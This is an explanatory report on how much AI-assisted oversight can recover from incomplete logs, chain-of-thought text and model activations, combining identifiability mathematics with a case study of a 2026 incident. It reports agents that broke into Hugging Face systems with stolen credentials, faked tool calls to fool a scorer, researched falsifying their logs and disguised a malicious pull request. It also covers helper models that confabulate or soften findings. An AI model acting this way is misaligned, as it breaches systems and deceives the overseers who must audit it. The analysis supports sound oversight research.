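# Limits on What AI-Assisted Oversight Can Recover from Incomplete Evidence About a Model

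## What overseers see, and what AI tools fill in

AI oversight means finding out what an AI system has done, or is inclined to do, and whether that is acceptable. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report for the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), applies the term to auditing a model before release, monitoring it while it runs and investigating after something goes wrong. Overseers increasingly use a second AI system to do this. It is now typical for one AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) to monitor another by reading its actions and the text in which it plans them, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

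Overseers sometimes have more evidence than they can read. In July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the evidence, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises. They had other AI agents do most of the reading, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and they spot-checked what they could.

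An account of this sort may be right because the evidence determines it or because the AI tool made a likely guess. The two cases look alike on the page, and distinguishing them requires some terms.

### The hidden record, the signal and the helper

The *target model* is the AI model under oversight. Its *hidden record* is everything it computed, reasoned and did, which no overseer sees in full. The overseer instead receives a *signal*, such as a log, a summary, a stretch of reasoning text or a set of numbers from inside the model. The *observation map* is the rule that turns the hidden record into the signal, including whatever the recording drops, blurs or garbles. A *helper* is an AI model that the overseer uses to read, summarize or reconstruct the evidence, and the final output is an account in ordinary language for a person.

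AI helpers are used in two overlapping lines of work. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided, often with other AI systems assisting the checkers. Taylor describes the question as whether oversight can become robust enough to train superhuman systems, and sets a weaker goal for ordinary oversight, which is to detect undesired behaviour or properties.

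In monitoring, a person or a program watches a system while it runs so that someone can step in when it makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's *monitorability* as how well an overseer can tell, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitoring system that starts with probes on the model's internal state, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The person who responds may well be reading a report that is itself based on another report.

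*Chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is worth reading. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones and can return to earlier layers only through the text the model has already written. A long enough series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through that text, which serves as working memory. On easier tasks, the model may write out its reasoning from habit or not at all. The researchers warn that even on hard tasks, the text may include only the benign-looking part of the reasoning and omit the incriminating part.

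An *activation* is the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one layer and one token. Activations are closer to the computation than the text is, but people need a tool to interpret them. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that checks the numbers for one property. Probes have started to enter production use, Taylor reports, while the more ambitious tools remain experimental. Like the text, one layer's activations are an incomplete record of the computation.

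### How signals fall short

Signals lose touch with the hidden record through omission, compression, noise and selection. The Hugging Face investigation ran into all of them.

The simplest problem is missing records. Most of the transcripts lacked a small amount of the agent's activity, partly because the container it worked in (an isolated computing environment) had reset and erased recent activity. An unknown share of the transcripts ended early, and individual actions had no timestamps. To estimate the loss, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the agents' shared message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from July 7 to July 13. Missing nearly a tenth hardly matters for finding out what most agents were working on, but it matters a great deal for finding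 out whether any agent ever did a particular thing. The investigators were able to estimate the missing times indirectly, and they checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved for them.

Summaries compress evidence and can leave out facts an overseer needs. One agent in the incident used stolen credentials to open a draft pull request (a proposed change to someone's code) in a private Hugging Face repository, giving a malicious change an innocuous description. The helper that wrote up the episode did not say explicitly that this was deceptive, and Wijk and colleagues judged the write-up substantially misleading as a result. Someone who read only the write-up could not have noticed the deception. Some compression also happens before any helper is involved. Schulz (2025) points out in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that a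 model writing out its reasoning must reduce a rich internal state to a sequence of discrete tokens, so the text omits some of that state.

Noise makes the surviving evidence hard to read or unreliable. The agents wrote in a private shorthand, with long strings of capitals and abbreviations. When the investigators paraphrased the agents' reasoning, they put angle brackets around the parts whose meaning they were unsure of. People also fill gaps with plausible guesses, and context does not always prevent mistakes. The investigators reasonably took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent.

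In selection, the target model influences its own record. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agent had faked tool calls (commands it issues to other software), so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer rather than human investigators. The investigators could not rule out subtler fakes. Selection is a worse problem than random loss. A container reset destroys evidence of good and bad actions alike, so a sample of what remains is still a rough guide to the whole. When an agent doctors its log, it removes the actions an overseer is looking for, so the remaining log is no longer representative.

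None of these is a fixed quantity, and UK AISI finds that several of the properties that make current models monitorable are weakening.

### Which questions the signal settles

Suppose an agent edits a file, and the log keeps only the versions from before and after the edit. The log would be the same whether or not the agent asked for permission first.

Some questions about the episode have a secure answer. Did the file change, and in which lines? Every history that could have produced this log gives the same answer, and a careful helper can read it off. A question of this sort is *identifiable*: any two hidden records that produce the same signal give it the same answer. In symbols, let h be a hidden record, O(h) the signal it produces and Q(h) the true answer to the question. Then

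Q is identifiable if, for every pair h and h′, O(h) = O(h′) implies Q(h) = Q(h′).

If chance affects what gets recorded, h includes the outcome of that chance. The question "Did the agent ask first?" fails the test because its answer is different for the two histories, even though they produce the same log. No helper, however capable, can tell from the log alone which history occurred.

In a middle case, called *partial identification*, the signal narrows the answer to a set of possibilities but doesn't determine which one is correct. If the log recorded its two copies of the file at 14:00 and 14:05, at least one edit happened in those five minutes, but the log doesn't show exactly when, or how many other edits there were.

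Identifiability depends on the question being asked, so a log or transcript can't be judged "good enough" in general. Even small changes of wording matter. A log showing that an agent edited a file proves a breach if the rule forbids any change to that file, but leaves the matter open if the rule allows changes with permission. Why the agent made the edit is even harder to determine, since a misread instruction and an intent to sabotage can produce identical files.

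The investigators found the same divide at a much larger scale. Their transcripts show agents researching ways to falsify their recorded actions but showing no interest in falsifying their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why the agents ignored this risk, and two explanations fit the evidence. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, which may have left these agents unconcerned about anyone reading them. Alternatively, the agents may have picked up the idea from the published paper on ExploitGym.

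### What a likely guess is worth

A helper does not fall silent when the log runs out. It has a *prior*, meaning what it would believe about the hidden record before seeing this particular signal. Say that in past cases agents asked permission 90% of the time. Let p be the probability that an edit leaves a log like this one. The log is the same whether or not the agent asked, so p is the same in both histories, and Bayes' rule gives

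P(asked | log) = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1p) = 0.9.

The p cancels. After reading the log, the helper is exactly where it was before.

If the helper answers "the agent asked first" every time, it is right about 900 times over 1,000 edits, and an overseer who graded helpers on accuracy alone might be pleased with it. But its answers don't depend on the logs at all, and the 100 or so edits it gets wrong are all the unauthorised ones, which are the cases oversight exists to catch.

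In those reports, the statement about permission is *filler*, meaning that it comes from the helper's prior and would be the same if the truth were different. Filler can be true, and here it is true nine times in ten, which is a large part of why a reader would come to trust it. The helper could use the same prior honestly by reporting that the log does not show whether the agent asked for permission, but that agents usually do.

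Better logging helps, but it may still leave the question open. Suppose the log now also records requests for permission but loses one in five of them. A recorded request shows that the agent asked, provided the agent cannot forge one. If no request appears, either the agent asked and the log lost the request, with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or the agent never asked, with probability 0.1. The chance that it asked therefore drops from 90% to 0.18/0.28, or about 64%. A helper that still answers "asked" with its old confidence is ignoring this evidence. But the missing request doesn't prove that the agent never asked, because the log can look the same either way.

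Wijk and colleagues had a second helper review the first one's write-up of the malicious pull request, and it replied that the first may have *overstated* the concern. It noted that the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board and, as far as the agent knew, "may have had approval from the repo owner". The investigators considered the behaviour straightforwardly malicious and deceptive. They had no specific evidence that either helper had played it down on purpose, but they had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used as a helper, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A helper that does this will tend to assume the agent had permission when the evidence doesn't show whether it did.

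AI helpers can also fill in details that the evidence could have settled. Another helper in the same investigation reported several differences between two sets of transcripts that turned out to be confabulated. A more careful helper, or a person with enough time, could have corrected the error by comparing the two sets, which were already in hand. But no one can recover the missing permission from the two versions of the file, however carefully they read them, so an overseer who wants to know about it has to get other evidence.

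### A proposal to translate unreadable reasoning

The importance of being able to monitor a model's reasoning is clearest in work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given AI system will probably not cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as a core pillar of the company's safety cases. Schulz sketches how a safety case might rest on chain of thought. Developers would first show that the model cannot do the dangerous thing without writing out its reasoning, and then that a monitor would catch that reasoning.

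The second half fails if the monitor cannot understand the text. A model might gradually develop a private dialect, hide a message in innocent-looking text, or reason with concepts that people do not have. Future designs might pass numbers from one step to the next without writing any words. For such cases, Schulz suggests a separate model that would translate the reasoning into readable text whenever someone needed to inspect it.

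In the suggested training, the target model receives a prompt, produces its unreadable reasoning and gives an answer. The translator, which starts as a copy of the target model, is given all three and writes a readable chain of thought. An earlier version of the model that never learned to encode its reasoning then scores the translation. The more likely this earlier model would have been to write that chain of thought, followed by that answer, from the same prompt, the higher the reward. A translation scores badly if it leads to a different answer or uses a code that the earlier model cannot follow.

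But the score does not depend on the original reasoning. Suppose the target model recommends cancelling a security audit because the audit would expose something it did, and the most common reason for cancelling an audit is cost. A translation about cost makes the answer look natural, so training would reward it whatever the model had actually been thinking, even though it is filler by the definition above.

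Schulz acknowledges that the reward may not capture whether the translation represents the actual reasoning, but hopes that a translator with no room to plan before it writes will default to the simplest strategy and report what it finds. A translator copied from the target model might also share any tendency it has to conceal things. The proposed first test avoids some of these difficulties by using reasoning whose meaning the researchers already know. They would train a model to swap certain words for others, check whether the translator swaps them back, and then move on to harder codes. Because they would know the code, they could tell whether the translator had recovered the reasoning or made up something fluent. If a model had developed its own way of reasoning, nobody would know the code, and Schulz leaves open how one would then rule out "plausible but inaccurate interpretations".

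## Mathematical bounds on recovering lost detail

Astronomers and microscopists also reconstruct things that their instruments record only in part. One method is *super-resolution*, which uses computation to recover detail finer than an instrument can resolve. Mathematicians have proved theorems that give exact conditions for recovering this detail and show how quickly the result worsens when the data contain noise. Almost none of these theorems concerns AI models, so applying them to oversight requires a further argument, which works better for some signals than for others.

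### Stars through a blurred lens

Suppose the hidden scene is a handful of point sources, such as stars, each with a position and a brightness. Any picture of them is a sum of waves, in which slow waves carry the broad shapes and fast waves carry the fine detail. An optical instrument passes waves up to some cutoff frequency and blocks the rest, so each star shows up as a blur. Candès and Fernandez-Granda (2012), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Super-Resolution*, write this down in one dimension. With positions t_j between 0 and 1, brightnesses a_j and cutoff frequency f_c, the data are

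y(m) = Σ_j a_j e^(−2πi·m·t_j) + noise, for every whole number m from −f_c to f_c.

The instrument returns 2f_c + 1 numbers and does not measure frequencies above f_c. In oversight terms, the stars are the hidden record, these numbers are the signal, and the formula is the observation map. The map is linear, so the signal from two stars together is the sum of their separate signals.

The *Rayleigh length* is roughly the width of the blur, and so the smallest gap at which a viewer can tell two stars apart. It is inversely proportional to the cutoff frequency, with a constant that varies from paper to paper. The *super-resolution factor* (SRF) is the ratio of the Rayleigh length to the finest spacing someone wants to recover. If the possible positions form a fine grid, this is the number of grid steps in one Rayleigh length. An SRF of 4 means trying to place stars four times more finely than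 the instrument resolves.

For an arbitrary scene, the lost detail cannot be recovered from the data, because adding a pattern made purely of fast waves would leave the data exactly the same. Such patterns form the *null space*, the set of differences between hidden records that do not change the data.

*Sparsity*, the assumption that the scene contains only a few sources, makes recovery possible. The difference between two distinct scenes of k sources each is a pattern of at most 2k points. Such a pattern always contains some slow waves, which the instrument detects if it takes at least 2k measurements, so the difference can't lie in the null space. Without noise, therefore, only one scene of k sources fits the data, however close together the sources are.

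In 1992 the statistician David Donoho studied how noise affects the recovery of sources on a grid finer than the Rayleigh length. He sought the worst-case error of the best possible method, which depends on how crowded the sources are. He measured crowding by a number r, allowing at most r sources in any stretch of r Rayleigh lengths. According to *The recoverability limit for superresolution via sparsity* (Demanet and Nguyen, 2014), he proved that the error lies between SRF^(2r−1) and SRF^(2r+1) times the noise, ignoring constants. At an SRF of 4, these bounds differ by a factor of 16.

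Noise matters so much because a pattern of a few points can almost vanish from the data, though it can't vanish completely. Candès and Fernandez-Granda give an example with 48 neighbouring grid points at an SRF of 4, where the lens lets through less than one part in 10^67 of a certain pattern, too little for any real measurement to detect.

### Separated sources and crowded sources

Lost detail can be recovered exactly if the sources are far enough apart. From all the scenes that fit the data, Candès and Fernandez-Granda choose the one with the smallest total brightness, counting negative values as positive. This is a convex optimization problem, which computers can solve efficiently. The chosen scene is exactly the true one when f_c is at least 128 and the sources are at least 2/f_c apart, or two wavelengths of the highest-frequency wave that gets through. The method requires no prior knowledge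 of how many sources there are, or even that the scene consists of points. It also finds faint stars hidden by the blur of a bright neighbour. Simulations by the same researchers suggest that the sources must be at least about one wavelength apart, so the two-wavelength condition isn't far from the weakest one that would work.

With noise, recovery is no longer exact, but the error stays below a constant times SRF² times the noise. At an SRF of 4, SRF² is 16. *Super-Resolution from Noisy Data* (Candès and Fernandez-Granda, 2012) extends the result to sources that don't sit on a grid, measuring the error after blurring both the truth and the reconstruction to the finer resolution. The exponent is 2 no matter how many sources there are.

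Demanet and Nguyen dropped the separation condition and let k sources sit anywhere on the grid, including side by side. They studied the *minimax error*: take each method's error on its worst scene with the worst noise of a given size σ, then find the method for which this is smallest. Writing E for that error, they proved that for a fine enough grid

c₁ · SRF^(2k−1) · σ ≤ E ≤ c₂ · SRF^(2k−1) · σ.

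This closed Donoho's gap for scenes with k sources in total, though not for his more general crowding condition. At an SRF of 4, the factor SRF^(2k−1) is 4 for one source, 64 for two and 1,024 for three. These figures omit the constants c₁ and c₂, which may depend on k, so they show how fast the difficulty grows with k, not the size of the error in any given case. *Stable super-resolution limit and smallest singular value of restricted Fourier matrices* (Li and Liao, 2018) later proved the same exponent with explicit constants for a finite row of sensors.

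A small example with four neighbouring grid points, numbered 0 to 3, shows where the exponent comes from. Scene A has sources of brightness 1 at point 0 and 3 at point 2. Scene B has sources of brightness 3 at point 1 and 1 at point 3. The two scenes have the same total brightness, the same centre and the same spread around it, and slow waves carry little other information. If θ is the angle through which a wave turns in one grid step, the data from the two scenes differ by |1 − e^(iθ)|³, or about θ³, and the lens passes only angles up to π/SRF. The largest difference is about 11% of the total brightness at an SRF of 4, 1.5% at an SRF of 8 and 0.2% at an SRF of 16. Each doubling of the SRF makes the scenes roughly eight times harder to tell apart, which matches the SRF³ rate for two sources.

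Liu and Zhang (2019), in *A mathematical theory of computational resolution limit in one dimension*, turned the problem round and asked how close sources can be at a given noise level. For a cluster of n sources, they showed that stable recovery of the positions is possible once the gaps exceed a distance proportional to

(1/Ω) · (σ/m)^(1/(2n−1)),

where Ω is the cutoff frequency, σ the noise and m the brightness of the faintest source. For two sources the formula contains a cube root, so halving the distance takes eight times less noise. For three sources it takes 32 times less. There is no fixed wall at the Rayleigh length, but the price of going beyond it rises steeply with the number of sources in the cluster.

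Counting the sources is easier than locating them. The exponent for counting is 1/(2n−2), so halving the distance for two sources requires only four times less noise. When the noise is low enough, an observer can therefore tell that there are two stars in some pairs that are too close together to locate reliably. As with the edited file and the missing request for permission, an observer can sometimes use a signal to answer one question but not a closely related one.

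### Why a better algorithm does not help

The lower bound on the minimax error applies to every possible method. Suppose the noise could be as large as the difference between the data from scenes A and B. Then scene B with noise could produce the same data as scene A without noise. A method has to give one answer for those data, and if the scenes are a distance D apart, that answer is at least D/2 away from one of them. More computing power doesn't help, because the data are the same in both cases. Choosing at random between the scenes doesn't reduce the worst average error below D/2 either. Demanet and Nguyen prove the bound by finding the pair of k-source scenes that are hardest to tell apart and applying this argument to them.

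Recovery improves only when the conditions of the problem change. One such change is separation between the sources, which rules out pairs like A and B. Separation helps partly even when only some of the sources are far apart. Li and Liao compared three sets of five sources that had the same smallest gap but whose largest clumps contained five, three and two sources. As the sources moved closer together, recovery became more sensitive to noise at very different rates for the three sets. For MUSIC, a widely used recovery algorithm, they proved that the exponent of this growth depends on the size of the largest clump, not the total number of sources.

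Positivity, the knowledge that no source has negative brightness, lets a fast algorithm succeed where it would otherwise fail, but it doesn't remove the hardest pairs, such as scenes A and B, which are both entirely positive. Morgenshtern and Candès (2015), in *Super-Resolution of Positive Sources*, proved that linear programming, a standard and fast method, can recover positive sources stably, with a quality that depends on how tightly the sources cluster. According to Demanet and Nguyen, this result needs no minimum separation. Liu, He and Ammari (2023), in *A mathematical theory of resolution limits for super-resolution of positive sources*, proved that positivity doesn't improve the exponent in the resolution limit. They also found that two sources whose waves are out of step can be easier to tell apart than two that are in step.

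Collecting more data of the same kind has limited value. Demanet and Nguyen's bound already assumes that the instrument records every frequency below the cutoff, so sampling that band more finely can't beat it. Averaging N independent exposures reduces the noise, but only by a factor of √N. Halving the resolvable distance for two sources requires an eightfold noise reduction, which would take 64 exposures. For three sources, it requires a 32-fold reduction, which would take 1,024.

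A different kind of measurement can recover much more detail. Candès and Fernandez-Granda point to two microscopy techniques, PALM and STORM, in which fluorescent probes switch on and off at random. Each frame shows only the few probes that are lit, and these are mostly well separated, so they are easier to locate than if all the probes were lit at once. Combining many frames gives a sharp picture of a crowded object.

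A restriction on which scenes are possible can also help, if it is correct. Suppose an astronomer assumes that the brighter star in every close pair is on the left. Only scene B satisfies this rule, so the method now has only one answer to return. But if the rule is false and the true scene is A, the method still returns B, which fits the data just as well. The part of the answer that comes from the rule is then filler. An AI helper trained on past cases applies restrictions of this kind that no one has stated.

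### From stars to features inside a model

Among the signals that overseers use, activations come closest to this mathematics. Many researchers work with the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that an activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each *feature* of the text, such as being a question or mentioning a dog. In symbols,

v = Dz,

where v is the activation, a list of d numbers. D is the *dictionary*, whose m columns are the feature directions, and z records how strongly each feature is present. Models seem to need far more features than they have neurons in a layer, so m is much larger than d and infinitely many choices of z give the same v. As with the stars, sparsity narrows them down. Any one text has only a few of the possible features, say k of them.

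Suppose first that the overseer already knows the dictionary. A classic condition for recovery uses its *coherence* μ, the largest overlap between any two directions when all have length 1. It is 0 if they are all at right angles and 1 if two of them point the same way or in opposite ways. If

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then no other combination of k or fewer features gives the same activation, and minimizing the sum of the absolute weights finds the right one. *The Use of Mutual Coherence to Prove ℓ¹/ℓ⁰-Equivalence in Classification Problems* (2019) credits the theorem to Donoho and Elad and to Gribonval and Nielsen. With μ = 0.1 the limit is 5.5, so the guarantee covers up to five active features. For noisy data, *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) gives the stricter condition (4k − 1)μ < 1, which at the same coherence covers only two.

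Dictionaries of the size researchers use have too much overlap between their directions for this guarantee to apply. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses 4,096 directions in a 768-dimensional space and allows 40 active features at a time. The Welch bound implies that at least two of any 4,096 directions in that space must overlap by 0.0325 or more. The guarantee would therefore cover at most 15 active features, even if the directions were arranged to overlap as little as possible.

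The coherence condition is sufficient but not necessary, and *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* notes that recovery often succeeds for much larger k. In the star problem, for a grid of 1,024 points at an SRF of 4, Candès and Fernandez-Granda calculate a coherence of about 0.90, which guarantees the recovery of only one source. Their theorem guarantees the recovery of about 64, provided they are well separated. If an overseer's dictionary fails the coherence test, the overseer loses that test's guarantee, but the features may still be recoverable.

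How much detail can be recovered from an activation also depends on the method used to read it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) compares linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, with methods that may use any calculation. With unrestricted methods, the number of neurons needed to store the features recoverably grows roughly in proportion to k, the number of active features. With linear probes it grows roughly as k², so doubling k about quadruples the neurons required. Giving the probe a threshold makes little difference. A probe may therefore miss a feature that the activation does determine, and in that case a better helper would recover more.

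### When the dictionary is unknown too

In practice, the overseer has to estimate both the dictionary D and z from the activations, which is like learning the shape of the lens from the same blurred pictures one is trying to sharpen. Researchers usually do this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on a large collection of activations to represent each one as a combination of a few directions and rebuild it from them.

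*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that success at rebuilding the activations doesn't show that the dictionary's directions are the right ones. Nelson and colleagues proved a stronger result. For some dictionaries, given any encoder (the part that determines which features are active), there is another that rebuilds the activations equally well but identifies different features as active on some inputs. Two overseers could therefore agree on every direction in the dictionary and still disagree about which features were present in a given activation.

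Two sparse autoencoders that both rebuild the activations accurately will provably have nearly the same directions and nearly the same active features, provided that the features in the data don't overlap too much and appear in varied enough combinations. This property, called identifiability, means that a second training run would give the same result. It doesn't guarantee that the result is right, since two runs could make the same mistake, but a method that lacks it can't be reliably right. In practice, separately trained autoencoders often give different results.

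Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, come closer to a claim about the true features. They assume that every activation is exactly a sparse combination of directions from a well-behaved dictionary, and that the data include every combination of K features, where K is the most that any text needs. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity fits the activations, apart from reorderings of the same entries. Any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features. This is a true identifiability theorem for activations, but it assumes that such features exist and, as the researchers say, doesn't prove it. Real text also won't contain every combination of K features, as the theorem requires.

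A second theorem in the same work drops the requirement of a perfect fit and guarantees that autoencoders too small to hold all the features still recover the most common ones. The guarantee covers a feature if its frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary. If frequencies fall off as the inverse square of a feature's rank, the number of features covered is on the order of the square root of the dictionary size. For an autoencoder with 131,072 entries, that is about 360 features, leaving out constants. Autoencoders in the paper's simulations recovered far more, so the bound is probably loose. But the guarantee leaves out rare features, which are likely to be the ones that interest an overseer looking for sabotage or deception.

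Peng and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 entries had a match in each of five larger ones. Between autoencoders trained on different data, 26% to 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for a standard method that doesn't use sparsity. These results are evidence that the directions aren't arbitrary. They are weaker evidence that the directions are exactly right, because two directions could be up to about 45 degrees apart and still count as a match.

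Some features would remain inseparable even if the hypothesis were true. If two features always occur together in the data, no method can tell from those data which direction belongs to which feature. Peng and colleagues show that if one feature occurs only when another does, as jazz occurs only with music, the directions are no longer strictly unique, although one can still tell when each feature is active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that ordinary sparse autoencoders fully recover the true features only when those features are extremely sparse.

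The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists identifiability as an unsolved problem for sparse autoencoders. One promising approach it describes is to fix a dictionary with low coherence first, then fine-tune the language model so that its activations are sparse combinations of those directions. A developer could do this before release, but because it changes the model, it would not help an investigator with activations already recorded from an ordinary model. The review adds that a feature may help reconstruct activations without contributing to the model's behavior. Even a complete and correct list of features for one layer might therefore not explain why an agent opened a particular file.

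### Logs and reasoning text

The bounds apply to logs, summaries and reasoning text only by analogy. No known linear map takes an agent's actions to the summary that a helper writes about them. A summary of two episodes is not the sum of their separate summaries, because a writer will leave out routine steps when something more dramatic happened. There is also no agreed measure of sparsity, since the same work might count as three decisions or three thousand commands. A summary a quarter as long as the transcript therefore doesn't have an SRF of 4 in a sense that would justify multiplying its errors by 64.

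The assumptions about noise also fail. The imaging theorems allow for hostile noise only up to a fixed total size, and a faked tool call like those in the Hugging Face incident has no obvious size to compare with that limit.

A linear log can lose detail that a lens of similar coarseness would preserve. For example, a counter might record how many megabytes an agent sent in each five-minute window. Even if the counter is exact and noise-free and the agent made only one transfer, an overseer can't tell from it when in the window the transfer happened, because the total is the same whenever it happened. A lens could locate a single star much more finely than the width of its blur, because the blur moves when the star does. How much detail an overseer can recover therefore depends on whether the detail changes the record, as well as on how coarse the record is.

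The argument about scenes A and B does carry over from telescopes to oversight, because it doesn't depend on waves or linearity. It applies to the edited file, whose log is the same whether or not the agent asked for permission. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the helper will still be wrong at least half the time about one of the two histories. The argument doesn't give a rate at which errors grow, but it suggests testing a conclusion by looking for another history that would leave the same log and reverse the answer.

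Failing to find such a history doesn't prove that the log is enough to answer the question. Demanet and Nguyen could identify the hardest pair of scenes because their model defines every possible scene, whereas no one has a complete list of what an agent might have done.

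## What a helper's prior knowledge can and cannot add

A helper may know much more than its overseer about how agents usually behave, how software fails and what an incident report normally contains. This knowledge improves its guesses but can't replace evidence missing from the signal. Information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, makes this limit exact. Research on medical scans and enlarged photographs shows what happens when software fills the gap anyway.

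### Processing a signal cannot add information

Let Q be the true answer to an overseer's question, S the signal and R the helper's report. The *mutual information* between Q and S, written I(Q; S), is the average amount by which seeing S reduces uncertainty about Q. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The *data-processing inequality* states that

I(Q; R) ≤ I(Q; S).

The helper's report can't contain more information about the truth than the signal did. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) gives the condition for this limit. The truth Q, the signal S and the report R must form a Markov chain, Q → S → R, meaning that the truth affects the report only through the signal. The condition places no limit on the helper's size, skill or prior. What the helper learned in training doesn't depend on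 how this particular episode went. A second helper that reads only the first one's report can't recover information about the truth that the first report left out.

In the example of the edited file, agents asked for permission 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the agent asked permission for any one edit. A log with only the two versions of the file does not reduce that uncertainty, and neither does a report based on that log alone.

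The better log, which also records requests but loses one in five, provides about 0.21 bits of information about whether the agent asked. It doesn't change the best guess. Even when no request appears, the agent more likely asked than not, so a helper trying to be right as often as possible still answers "asked" every time and scores no higher than before. But the overseer can now tell which answers are safe. The log shows a request for 72% of edits, and the remaining 28% include every unauthorised one.

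### Extra evidence and extra computation

A helper can exceed the limit set by the signal if it has *side information*, meaning evidence E about the hidden record that reaches it some other way. The limit then rises to I(Q; S, E), the information that S and E together provide about Q.

Access to the target model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or to its training data is side information of this kind. A copy of the target model may understand abbreviations that the target picked up in training, which is one advantage of Schulz's proposal to start the translator as a copy. But the weights are the same in every episode, so an overseer can mostly learn the model's habits from them. With a copy, an overseer could find out how often the target model asks before editing a file, but not whether it asked in a particular episode. Finding that out would require replaying the run with the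 same inputs and random choices, and a record of those is already evidence about the episode.

Overseers need to know what a helper had access to, because a correct detail in its report that isn't in the log may have come from another source or a good guess. Verbalizers, the helpers that describe activations in words, sometimes answer from their own general knowledge.

Computation helps in a different way. Mutual information includes everything that a reader with unlimited computing power could extract from a signal, even if no actual reader could extract it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with an opponent's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but a person who reads them without decrypting them learns nothing about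 those plans.

Xu and colleagues define *usable information* for a reader with limited means. Let F be the set of prediction methods open to that reader. Each method assigns probabilities to the possible answers and pays a penalty of −log p if it gave the true answer probability p. Write H_F(Q | S) for the lowest average penalty that any method in F can achieve when it sees S, and H_F(Q) for the lowest it can achieve without S. Then

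I_F(S → Q) = H_F(Q) − H_F(Q | S).

If F contains every possible method, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If F contains only methods for reading plain language, it is close to zero for the encrypted messages and rises once someone decrypts them. Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating information, in violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it better, as processing that makes existing information more usable without creating new information.

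A helper can assist an investigator by interpreting the Hugging Face agents' private shorthand, though everything it correctly finds was already in the transcripts. Its interpretations are hard to check. With the textbook version of RSA, a widely used cipher, anyone can check a proposed decryption by encrypting it with the public key and comparing the result with the intercepted message. An improvised shorthand has no such key, so the investigator needs another check, such as whether an interpretation fits what the agents did next.

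The definition also suggests a simple test, scoring the same helper with and without the signal. The helper that always answers "asked" scores the same both times. Ordinary mutual information is hard to estimate for data with many dimensions, but Xu and colleagues prove that researchers can estimate usable information reliably from samples if the methods in F aren't too complex. Usable information is proportional to the *fraction of variance explained* when the methods in F are linear and all assume the same spread of errors. This reconstruction score is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average.

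### One bit and sixteen causes

How often must a helper be wrong, given how little the signal holds? *Fano's inequality* gives a lower limit. For M equally likely answers, with information in bits,

P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(Q; R) + 1) / log₂ M.

Suppose a table has vanished from a database and each of 16 processes is equally likely to have deleted it, so M = 16 and log₂ M = 4. If the log gives 1 bit of information about which process did it, the helper's report gives at most 1 bit too, and the probability of naming the wrong process is at least 1 − 2/4, or one half.

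How close a helper's error rate can get to one half depends on what the log's 1 bit of information is about. If the log shows only which of two groups of eight processes contains the culprit, the helper can only guess among the eight and will be wrong 7/8 of the time. A log that identifies the culprit in a quarter of cases and is otherwise blank also provides 1 bit (a quarter of 4), but the lowest possible error rate is 3/4 × 15/16, about 70%. A log that always lists one process as the culprit, correctly 49% of the time and otherwise at random from the other fifteen, again provides 1 bit, and the lowest possible error rate is 51%.

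So Fano's lower bound on error is nearly exact for the log that always names a suspect, but far below the lowest achievable error for the log that splits the suspects into groups. The bound can show that a task is hopeless, but a low bound doesn't show that the task is feasible. The number of bits also doesn't capture differences that matter to an overseer. The log that splits the suspects identifies the culprit's group with certainty. The log that is usually blank lets the overseer be certain of the culprit a quarter of the time, provided the helper doesn't fill in the blanks with guesses.

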